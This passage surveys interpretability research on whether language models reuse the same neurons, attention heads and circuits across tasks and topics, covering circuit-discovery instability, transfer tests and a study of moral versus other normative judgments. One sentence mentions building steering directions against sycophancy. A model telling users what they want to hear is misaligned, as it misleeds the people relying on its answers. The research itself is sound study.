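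The relationship between overlap and accuracy also held within individual models, which suggests it doesn't arise only because more capable models have more of both. A model's answer to a worded sum was almost always wrong when the neurons for digits contributed little, and more likely to be right, though far from certain, when they contributed a lot. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared the two predictors, the model's own uncertainty predicted errors about as well as the neurons' contribution in English and better in the other two languages.

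These results support the link between reuse and generalisation for one skill in several formats, but they don't explain why addition and science questions should use the same MLP blocks.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared neuron circuits for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. As the circuits grew, the overlap between all three first rose and then fell, which suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, while other neurons are specific to one format. Li and Subramani, by contrast, found low reuse of neurons at every cut-off from 1 to 30 per cent. Both findings can be right, because the first study compared circuits for whole formats and the second compared circuits for single examples.

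### Shared attention heads

Earlier work on circuit reuse concentrated on attention heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, IOI and Colored Objects. In Colored Objects, the model reads a list of objects and their colours and has to give the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to copy the right word from several candidates in the prompt.

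Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. The circuits differed mainly in how the model chose which word to copy. In IOI, three heads suppressed attention to the repeated name, so that the model copied the other one. In Colored Objects, three different heads conveyed which object the question was about. The suppressing heads were active there too, but spread their effect over all the colours.

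GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more like the one for IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and later heads changed as they had predicted. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than overlap alone. Li and Subramani object that such studies don't rule out that the shared parts are needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that in GPT-2 Small, the circuit other researchers had found for choosing a number greater than a given one shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

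*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that sharing depends on how closely two tasks are related. The researchers translated the outputs of attention heads into words and looked for heads whose top ten words included a description of the task. On a prompt about the capital of Japan, for example, some heads produced "cities". In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used a distinct set. On average, 73 per cent of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples.

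Yang and colleagues selected heads whose output named the task, which excluded MLP blocks and most general-purpose heads. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the overlap that Li and Subramani found.

They also found that a shared head can carry different information for different tasks. The head that produced "cities" for capitals produced "companies" when the model had to name a product's maker. Copying the heads' average activity from another prompt for the same task into a prompt with no instructions raised accuracy. Activity from a related task didn't have the same effect, even though the two tasks shared some of the heads. A developer who wanted to change how the model performs one of these tasks would therefore do better to alter what the heads write to the hidden state than to disable them.

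### Neurons for different kinds of text

All the comparisons so far are between tasks. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, came closer to comparing topics. Using a technique called selective pruning, they ranked the MLP neurons of Mistral 7B by how active they were on each of 19 collections of text relative to general text. For each collection, they then disabled the top-ranked neurons until the model's next-token accuracy on that collection fell by about 20 per cent.

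The table shows the accuracy that remained in four cases, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy. EuroParl contains European Parliament proceedings, and PhilPapers contains philosophy papers.

| Neurons disabled for | Code | Biology | EuroParl | PhilPapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Biology | 100 | 78 | 97 | 97 |
| EuroParl | 100 | 100 | 78 | 98 |
| PhilPapers | 97 | 94 | 44 | 78 |

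Code and biology show a clear double dissociation, since each lost 22 per cent when the researchers disabled its own neurons and almost nothing when they disabled the other's. But the labels may not describe what the neurons do. Disabling the PhilPapers neurons did far more damage to EuroParl than to PhilPapers itself. EuroParl is multilingual, so these neurons may have had more to do with languages other than English than with philosophy.

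A model can also answer questions about a subject without the neurons it uses to predict text on that subject. Disabling neurons for legal texts had little effect on the model's scores on professional law questions, although disabling neurons for medical papers did lower its scores on exam questions about medicine and anatomy.

Some of this structure doesn't depend on learning. When Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the selection on a Mistral network with random weights, the collections overlapped in a similar pattern, although the overlaps tended to be lower in the trained model. As with probes on untrained networks, texts that share tokens probably activate the same neurons. The code and biology texts differ in vocabulary and punctuation as well as topic, so the dissociation may partly reflect those differences.

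The researchers also deliberately kept the losses fairly mild. When they aimed for an 80 per cent loss in a parallel experiment with an image classifier, the neurons were much less selective. The researchers didn't disable attention heads in either model.

### Tasks and topics

A task is what the model has to do, and a topic is what the text is about. ARC Easy is a single task that covers many scientific topics, and one topic can appear in several tasks. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) analyzed circuits as sets of connections between components. They found that calculating an expression and spelling it out in words involve different circuits, even when the expression is the same, while calculating with digits and calculating with number words involve similar circuits.

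Warnings and sales pitches fall somewhere in between, since they differ in purpose and content but both require fluent prose about a product. Even addition and science questions share many MLP blocks, so warnings and sales pitches probably do too, and disabling whole blocks is unlikely to affect only one of these two tasks. Li and Subramani raise a similar concern about methods that edit particular weight matrices, but say their results apply less directly to steering.

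It is harder to say whether the two kinds of product text would have separate neurons. Among the six tasks, the closest comparison may be the two ARC sets, which have the same format and differ mainly in difficulty. Their neuron circuits overlap far more than those of any other pair, so the near-zero overlap between unrelated tasks may not extend to product text. All six tasks also have short answers with one correct solution, whereas a warning is many words long and can be written in many acceptable ways.

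## Different circuits found for the same task

Comparing the circuits for two tasks is informative only if repeated searches for the same task find roughly the same circuit, and often they don't. Two searches can return circuits that share less than half their connections, even though both circuits do the task well. So if warnings and sales pitches turned out to have different circuits, that alone wouldn't show that the model handles them differently.

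### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and it has to continue with the target. With three words instead of five, for example, it should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D.

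The words were grouped into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. All the words were lowercase, and each band had the same mix of word lengths. A control condition used words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often, as in ordinary text.

The researchers used five conditions and five open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they generated three separate sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each set, for a total of 75 circuits.

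ACDC, the method used to extract the circuits, works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the activity along the edge with activity from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated five words. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
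|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385, close to the 0.366 overlap between circuits for different bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that common and rare words have their own circuits. The difference between same-band and cross-band overlap is statistically reliable in every model, but it is never larger than 0.032.

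The last two columns show how well a circuit extracted from one band works on the others. On average, it works almost as well as on its own band, but in the 1.4B model, circuits transferred less well from common to rare words. Circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72 per cent on rare words, while circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on common words. The circuits for rare words are slightly larger and tend to include the edges of the circuits for common words, which may explain the asymmetry.

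### Phantom specialization

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization. The circuits look specialised for different inputs, but they do the same job.

They attribute the different circuits to redundant routes in the model. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC can delete the first head's edge with little effect. The second head's edge then becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. With a slightly different sample of prompts, ACDC might have kept the first head instead, producing a different circuit even though the model worked the same way both times.

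The circuits have a common core, as they should if this is right. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99 per cent of the full circuit's performance. Edges that appear in all five conditions recover far less, only 14 per cent in the 1.4B model. Redundancy would also produce this result, because an edge drops out of the stricter set if even one of the five searches finds another route.

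In another experiment, which didn't use the extracted circuits, the researchers copied the last token's hidden state at a late layer from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the models above 70M, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Later layers can therefore use the hidden state about equally well whichever band it comes from.

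Word frequency did affect how early the models settled on their final answer. They did so about 61 to 72 per cent of the way through the layers for common words, and 78 to 90 per cent for rare ones. So a difference in when the answer emerges doesn't imply a different circuit.

Warnings and sales pitches use different words, some rarer than others. On this evidence, we should expect the circuits extracted for them to differ somewhat even if the model uses the same mechanism to write both.

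### Whole components and single edges

The result of a transfer test depends on which edges keep their normal activity when the researcher runs a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit keep it. Node-level evaluation is more lenient because all of a component's outgoing edges keep their normal activity if at least one of them is in the circuit.

Node-level evaluation can make a big difference, because every later component receives what an early component adds to the hidden state. The circuit might include one of these connections, while node-level evaluation restores hundreds of others that ACDC had deleted.

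Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the edges common to all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, these edges reach about 12 per cent accuracy at edge level and about 97 per cent at node level, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model.

A node-level test can make an incomplete circuit look complete and two different circuits look interchangeable. This also limits what earlier counts of shared parts can show. Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 per cent of their heads, but they counted whole heads, so the figure doesn't show whether the tasks use the same connections between those heads.

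### Models trained to use two mechanisms

The copying circuits may have transferred only because the tests can't detect real differences. To check, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. If the prompt began with the other, the model had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling MLP blocks impaired the memorised answers but not copying.

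The tests detected this double dissociation in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected by chance. A circuit was almost always right on its own rule but averaged only 58 per cent accuracy on the other, where guessing would give 50.

The control shows that the method can detect two cleanly separated mechanisms in a small model, but not that it would detect two partly separate mechanisms in a large pretrained model, which is the more likely situation for warnings and sales pitches.

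### Limits of the copying result

The researchers repeated the main tests on a grammatical task in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a misleading noun. Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, and the shared core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits for rare words were no longer systematically larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

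The transfer test could not reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own band smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. In the copying task, there was an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to how they disabled edges, because it disappeared when they set the activity to zero instead. This explanation is convincing for the 160M model, but in the three larger models, setting edges to zero left almost no performance to compare.

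ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so two kinds of input could use the same edge at different tokens and their circuits would look identical. Its circuits also don't separate the features inside a component, so two categories could pass every transfer test and still depend on different features.

### Circuits with almost nothing in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that perform the same task, mainly the recipient-naming task (IOI) in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

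Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each answer every question correctly with all other edges set to zero. They share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would overlap by about 1.9 per cent. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and even without the penalty only 20 edges did.

The two circuits don't seem to be simple backups for each other. When Chen and colleagues removed one of them from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, even though more than 90 per cent of the other circuit's edges were still in place. Either the few shared edges matter a great deal, or activity elsewhere in the model interferes with a circuit that works well alone. The intact model doesn't necessarily rely on a circuit that can do the task in isolation.

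How different the circuits are also depends on the search objective. With another discovery method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.34 when each circuit had to reproduce the model's full range of predictions, but 0.06 when each only had to rank the correct name above another. The second requirement is looser, so many more circuits can meet it.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar redundancy among neurons in three small models. One of his questions was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but the models said "Simba" when he set 12 selected neurons to the activity they have when the question is who the main character is. He repeated this with other two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed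 the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its original answer.

The neurons had nearly the same effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much weaker ones on other questions. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model.

Another of his experiments shows how a transfer test can mislead. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for new questions. But replacing their activity with that from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Similarly, a circuit for warnings might transfer to sales pitches because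 both need the same general-purpose parts, regardless of how the model handles the information specific to each.

### When transfer fails within one task

The copying experiment changed only the choice of words. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) also changed the form of the problem. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one, and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

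| Result of the transfer test | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap between circuits is a very weak predictor of transfer here. Pairs that transfer in both directions overlap no more than pairs that transfer in only one. Any loss larger than the measurement noise counted as a failure, which is a strict standard, but some losses were large. In one task, the model reads which object is in each box and has to name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first object preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27 per cent on questions about the eighth.

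Inputs that differ only in vocabulary can have interchangeable circuits, but changing the form of the problem may lead the model to use a partly different mechanism, so phantom specialization does not explain every difference between circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits.

Rai and colleagues also found that mixing two tasks in one dataset can make separate circuits look like one. A circuit for addition was useless for the box task, and the box task's circuit was nearly useless for addition. But a circuit extracted from an equal mixture worked about as well on each task as that task's own circuit, because it combined edges from both. If a researcher puts fire hazards, drug interactions and legal disclaimers into one set of warnings, the resulting circuit could likewise combine several mechanisms.

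### Similar accuracy with different mistakes

Mahale (2026) disputes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that different circuits for one task are interchangeable. He kept the model (GPT-2 Small) and the task (IOI) fixed and varied the analysis settings, using only options from published software. This produced 7,561 circuits, and the median pair shared only 4 per cent of their edges.

Two circuits agreed on whether a given question was answered correctly about 60 per cent of the time. To find out how much of this was coincidence, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

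κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two circuits are each right half the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 50 per cent of questions, and κ will be 0. If they always agree, κ is 1. Mahale found a κ of 0.015, so the circuits succeeded on the same questions hardly more often than they would by chance.

This is weaker evidence against phantom specialization than it may seem. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size performed little better than chance. The largest circuits were all about 95 per cent accurate and agreed on 92 per cent of questions, but even their κ stayed below 0.05 because they made different mistakes.

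The copying circuits may have the same problem. In the models with more than 70M parameters, they agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, but circuits this accurate would agree on about 77 to 91 per cent even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence that these circuits share a mechanism comes mainly from the common core and the swapped hidden states.

Mahale's results also give reason for caution about claims that a behaviour happens at a particular depth. The depth of the circuits depended on the settings, with 48 per cent mainly in the early layers and 44 per cent mainly in the late layers. Differences in size explained some of this variation, but even when two circuits were the same size, they were concentrated in different parts of the network in 27 per cent of pairs.

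### How to compare two categories

These experiments suggest a procedure for finding out whether warnings and sales pitches have different circuits:

1. Extract several circuits for each category, each from a new sample of texts and with the same settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
2. Compare the overlap between categories with the overlap within each category. Only the difference between the two can be evidence of specialization.
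3. Run each circuit on new texts from its own category and from the other, keeping only the edges in the circuit.
4. Repeat the transfer test with circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit may transfer better just by including more of the model.

If circuits overlap by 0.45 within a category and 0.43 between categories, and each circuit works equally well on both categories, that would be no evidence of separate mechanisms. Overlaps of 0.8 within a category and 0.2 between categories, with each circuit performing near chance on the other category, would be strong evidence. If only the circuit for warnings works on both warnings and sales pitches, processing warnings may require everything that processing sales pitches requires, plus something more.

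A developer who wants to disable one category also needs ablation tests. Even if neither circuit alone can produce the other category, the two may share a few essential edges, in which case disabling one circuit would damage both categories.

Unstable edges may matter less to a developer who plans to steer the model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering directions from circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, circuits from different samples of examples overlapped by 0.58. The resulting directions were still almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical.

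## Moral judgments compared with other judgments

Texts about different topics usually also differ in wording and form, so the separate neurons for code and biology are hard to interpret. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, removed most of the differences in wording and form for one category, moral judgment. They found that 14 open models use largely the same attention heads to judge cruelty, carelessness and bad manners. The models also contain information about which kind of judgment is being made, but removing it weakens their moral verdicts by only a few per cent.

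### Three things a "moral" head could respond to

A model that has to continue "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may prefer "justified" to "wrong". Activation patching can find the attention heads that move this preference, but it doesn't show what they respond to. The prompt is about a moral matter, it asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and it contains the word "morally". Each of these suggests a different reading of the same head:

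| The head responds to | Its role in moral and in other judgments of conduct | Its role without the word "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger in moral judgments | Unchanged |
| Judgment by any norm | The same in both | Unchanged |
| The word "morally" | The same in both, if the word is there | Small |

An experiment that compares moral prompts only with neutral ones can't distinguish the first two readings. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered a model's moral judgments and checked that its outputs on neutral prompts stayed identical. This rules out a general disturbance of the model, but the steering could still have changed the model's judgments about table manners.

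The same problem would arise with warnings. A head that is active on "Warning: keep the heater away from curtains" and inactive on a description of a heater might respond to hazards, to advice of any kind, or to the word "Warning".

### Pairs that differ in one respect

To tell the readings apart, Liga and colleagues wrote three kinds of short matched pairs. In moral pairs, one version is morally worse than the other. In the second kind, one version is worse by another norm (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence). In descriptive pairs, one thing or situation is worse than another, but nobody's conduct is being judged.

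| Standard | Shared wording | Better version adds | Worse version adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetics | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
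| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same length. The moral pairs and the pairs about other norms also use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions.

Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four raters chose the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

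The researchers gave each model every pair with the cue word ("Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally") and without it ("… is"). Both prompts began with two sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, so that the model would continue with a similar word. To score each version, they added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". If the comforting version scored +0.5 and the mocking version −0.3, the model's preference for the better version would be the difference, 0.8.

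The 14 models are base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Equal shares for moral and other norms

The researchers had first searched each model for heads that looked moral, using an older set of 73 moral pairs and 32 neutral ones. They kept the top ten heads in each model and tested them on the new pairs. They patched each head's output from the better version of a pair into the worse one and measured how far the score moved. They then expressed each head's effect as a share:

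share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects on the same pair

Suppose the effects of all the model's heads add up to 3.0 on a moral pair, of which the ten heads contribute 0.6, and to 1.5 on an etiquette pair, of which they contribute 0.3. The ten heads' raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but their share of the total is 20 per cent on both pairs.

The main result is the ten heads' average share on moral pairs divided by their average share on pairs about other norms. A ratio of 1 means that the heads contribute the same average share on both kinds of pairs.

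| Prompt | Ratio, averaged over 14 models | 97.5% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With "morally" | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.07 |
| Without "morally" | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |

Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues decided to count an interval entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference. Both intervals fall within that range, so the heads don't respond to moral content in particular. They don't depend on the word "morally" either, since without it they still carry four to five times the share that ten random heads do. This leaves the second reading, that the heads respond to judgment by any norm.

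The heads seem to help the model tell good from bad in general, not just judge conduct. They carry about a fifth more of the effect for pairs about other norms than for descriptive pairs, but this could be because the descriptive pairs are about things and the others are about people. To check, the researchers added 58 descriptive pairs about people, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue word, the heads' share of the effect on these pairs was the same as on the pairs about other norms. With the cue word, it was about halfway between their shares for the two original groups.

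The older pairs might have led the researchers to the wrong heads, so they chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. These heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04 with the cue word and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen in the same way on pairs about other norms favoured those pairs by 1.01 and 1.12 respectively, so the search for moral heads did no better than the search for heads that favour other norms.

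Moral verdicts also form at about the same depth as other verdicts. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the better version into the worse one, layer by layer, and recorded the first layer where this recovered half of the preference. With the cue word, that layer was the same for both kinds of norm in seven models and within one layer in six others. Adding the word "morally" had a much larger effect, moving the point from about 53 to 67 per cent of the way through the network. Researchers who compare moral prompts that contain a cue word with other prompts that don't could easily mistake this shift for a moral stage of processing.

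### Disabling the ten heads

Liga and colleagues also disabled all ten heads, by setting their outputs to the average, and measured how much of the preference disappeared. With the cue word, the median loss was 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. Without it, the losses were 18 and 21 per cent. These results show neither a selective loss nor a double dissociation. Disabling ten random heads removed about 1 per cent of the preference on average, although in four of the 14 models at least one of 20 random sets removed as much as the chosen heads.

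The researchers also tested the heads on sentences they hadn't written, using 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of short first-person accounts labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Disabling the ten heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the two groups' average scores, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. The scenarios are all moral, so this result supports the heads' importance but doesn't show whether they are specific to morality.

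The heads may partly serve to produce words like "good" and "wrong". When the models instead chose between the two versions by answering A or B, disabling the heads still removed a median of 24 per cent of the preference on moral pairs. But this reduction was larger than for every random set in only six of the 14 models. Two of those six also lost the ability to say which option contained a given word, a task that requires no judgment. The evidence for shared heads is therefore much stronger when models give verdicts in evaluative words than when they choose between options.

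The ten heads also account for only part of the verdict. In most models, more than half of the preference remains without them, and some of the remaining computation could be specific to morality. The researchers looked for neurons and features specific to morality and found mostly small effects.

### Three errors that make a component look specific

In their first search, Liga and colleagues found heads and features that looked clearly moral. They traced this appearance to three errors, any of which could just as easily affect a search for warning heads or sales heads.

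The first error is to compare raw effects instead of shares. In the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86 per cent) had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the neutral controls, but it is implausible that so many heads specialise in morality. Averaged over all heads, effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so nearly any head would have passed the test. When the researchers replaced the neutral controls with pairs about other norms, which had the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs, the factor fell to 1.03. The excess must have come from the neutral controls' different endings, answer words and subject matter rather than from moral content.

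A second error is to put the controls in a different frame, meaning the fixed text around each phrase. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". In Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers found 91 SAE features that distinguished the two groups, and then swapped the last words:

| Content | Last word | Average activation of the 91 features |
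|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |
| Neutral | typically, or a similar word | 0.001 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |

The features responded much more to the last word than to the content. Without the swap, they would have appeared to detect moral text very well.

The third error is to test components on the same pairs used to select them. Some heads score highly on a particular set of pairs partly by chance, and choosing the highest scorers guarantees that some of these heads are included. The researchers discarded one analysis of features, in which correcting for selection reduced two measures of specificity from 17.85 and 19.56 to 1.92 and 1.49.

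Fresh pairs solve most of this problem, but heads chosen on one kind of pair may still slightly favour that kind, because any two sets of pairs divide their effects among the heads a little differently. The mirror-image search controls for this. For warnings and sales pitches, it would mean also choosing heads on sales pitches, then checking whether the warning heads favour warnings more than the sales heads favour sales pitches.

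### Features that detect the word "morally"

The new pairs confirmed the result of the swap. In 14 SAE dictionaries trained on seven of the models, Liga and colleagues tested the features that had separated moral from neutral prompts in the first search. When the prompt ended in "morally", these features were 70 to 99 per cent as active on descriptive pairs as on moral ones. A phrase about a good harvest activated them almost as much as one about a crying child. Removing the word cut their activity on moral pairs to between 1 and 33 per cent of its earlier level.

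Other endings had intermediate effects. In the dictionaries beyond the first few layers, the features reached about 79 per cent of their original activity with "ethically", 50 per cent with "socially" and 31 per cent with "logically". Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" activated them barely more than giving no cue. The features appear to detect a kind of word at the position where the researchers measured their activity.

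*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about features that supposedly represent reasoning. Many features chosen by comparing reasoning text with other text were better explained as responses to the language that accompanies reasoning. This may depend on the type of dictionary. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) found that features computed over chunks of text relied less on individual tokens than ordinary SAE features did. It tested them on passages that kept the reasoning but removed words such as "wait", and on passages that kept those words but removed the reasoning.

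*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) observes the model on 54 moral prompts and proposes that a prompt's vocabulary determines which family of features dominates. The feature results for "morally" fit this hypothesis, but the ten heads have nearly the same role whichever cue word the prompt contains.

Failing to find moral features with SAEs is also weak evidence that a model has none. The SAEs reproduced each hidden state fairly well but missed most of the difference between the two versions of a pair, and that difference determines the verdict.

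### Information about the moral standard

The models can distinguish moral matters from other matters. The researchers gave each model five example sentences followed by a phrase to complete, such as "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of". Across the 14 models, the most probable of the five standards matched the human raters' choice on 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

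This information is present even when the model isn't asked for it. Liga and colleagues applied a Jacobian lens to the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. The lens uses a layer's hidden state and a linear approximation of the remaining layers to estimate which words the model is about to produce. On prompts that ended in "is", the lens's probability for moral words distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

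The researchers also tested whether the verdict depended on this information. The lens provides a direction that distinguishes moral words from words for the other standards. Removing this direction from one layer, or replacing it with the direction for safety words, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models. The preference on pairs about other norms fell by about half as much or not at all. Since the direction comes from the model's vocabulary rather than the pairs, the third error can't explain this result. But with "morally" in the prompt, the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

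To separate the moral standard from the topic, the researchers wrote "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The two situations are almost the same, but only the first puts someone else at risk. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin about 90 per cent of the time, so the hidden state seems to represent the moral standard as well as typical moral topics.

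The same test undermined another finding, that disabling a few hundred neurons in four Llama models weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9 per cent and left other verdicts almost unchanged. On the twins, disabling these neurons in Llama 3.2 1B weakened the moral verdict by 5.9 per cent and the prudential verdict by 5.4 per cent. The neurons apparently respond to the kinds of situation that appear in moral examples, regardless of who bears the risk.

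In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) also found moral information in directions, using separate probes for six areas of morality, including care, fairness and loyalty. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the six areas are distinct but have something in common. What they have in common may not be moral, because each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, and the paper leaves open whether the probes all respond to emotionally charged text.

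### Changing moral verdicts alone

A developer might want a model to judge cruelty more harshly without becoming harsher about untidy hedges. Disabling the shared heads would weaken both judgments, and steering along the direction from worse to better versions would also change both. When Liga and colleagues added this direction at three quarters of the network's depth, every kind of verdict became more favourable in all 14 models, by 40 to 240 per cent of the usual preference. The direction computed from moral pairs alone was also close to the one computed from pairs about other norms (cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94), so the overlap isn't just a result of studying whole heads.

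Adding the direction that distinguishes moral pairs from other pairs made the models more likely to call something a moral matter. But when they had to judge the same phrases as good or bad without the cue word, it made all their verdicts more negative, including those on descriptive pairs. It was easier to change how the models labeled a situation than to change their moral verdicts without affecting their other verdicts.

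Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, had more success steering moral answers. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and built directions for five areas of morality. As a control, they used breaches of social convention in the same format. Adding the moral directions shifted the models' moral answers predictably. But to show that a developer can change moral verdicts separately, an experiment would also have to check that verdicts on manners and prudence stay the same.

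The evidence for shared heads comes from short English phrases and one-sentence scenarios, in open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Even the instruction-tuned models only completed sentences and never answered a user. Choosing between "good" and "bad" may be the step that all norms have in common, while a longer answer would also have to explain who is harmed or which duty someone has broken. Models may rely more on information specific to morality when they write such explanations, but Liga and colleagues didn't test this.

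## Language, arithmetic and reasoning about other minds

Language models use the same attention heads to judge acts as cruel and to judge them as careless, which isn't surprising because the two judgments take similar abilities. The strongest evidence that models use separate parts comes from comparing broader abilities that have much less in common, such as grammar and arithmetic. In six large models, interfering with the neurons that matter most for grammar hardly affected other abilities such as arithmetic, and the reverse was also true. The separation is weaker for reasoning about other people's minds, and it fades as researchers include more neurons.

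### The division of labour in the brain

Many neuroscientists think that language and reasoning depend on different regions of the human brain. To find the language regions, they scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and keep the regions that respond more strongly to the sentences. This method, called a functional localizer, identifies regions that respond to both grammar and word meaning, but not to mathematics, computer code or thinking about what other people believe. Mathematics, logic and code engage a different network, and so do reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds (theory of mind). Critics say this view relies too heavily on brain scans, and some question whether language use can be divided this way at all.

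### 46 tasks in six large models

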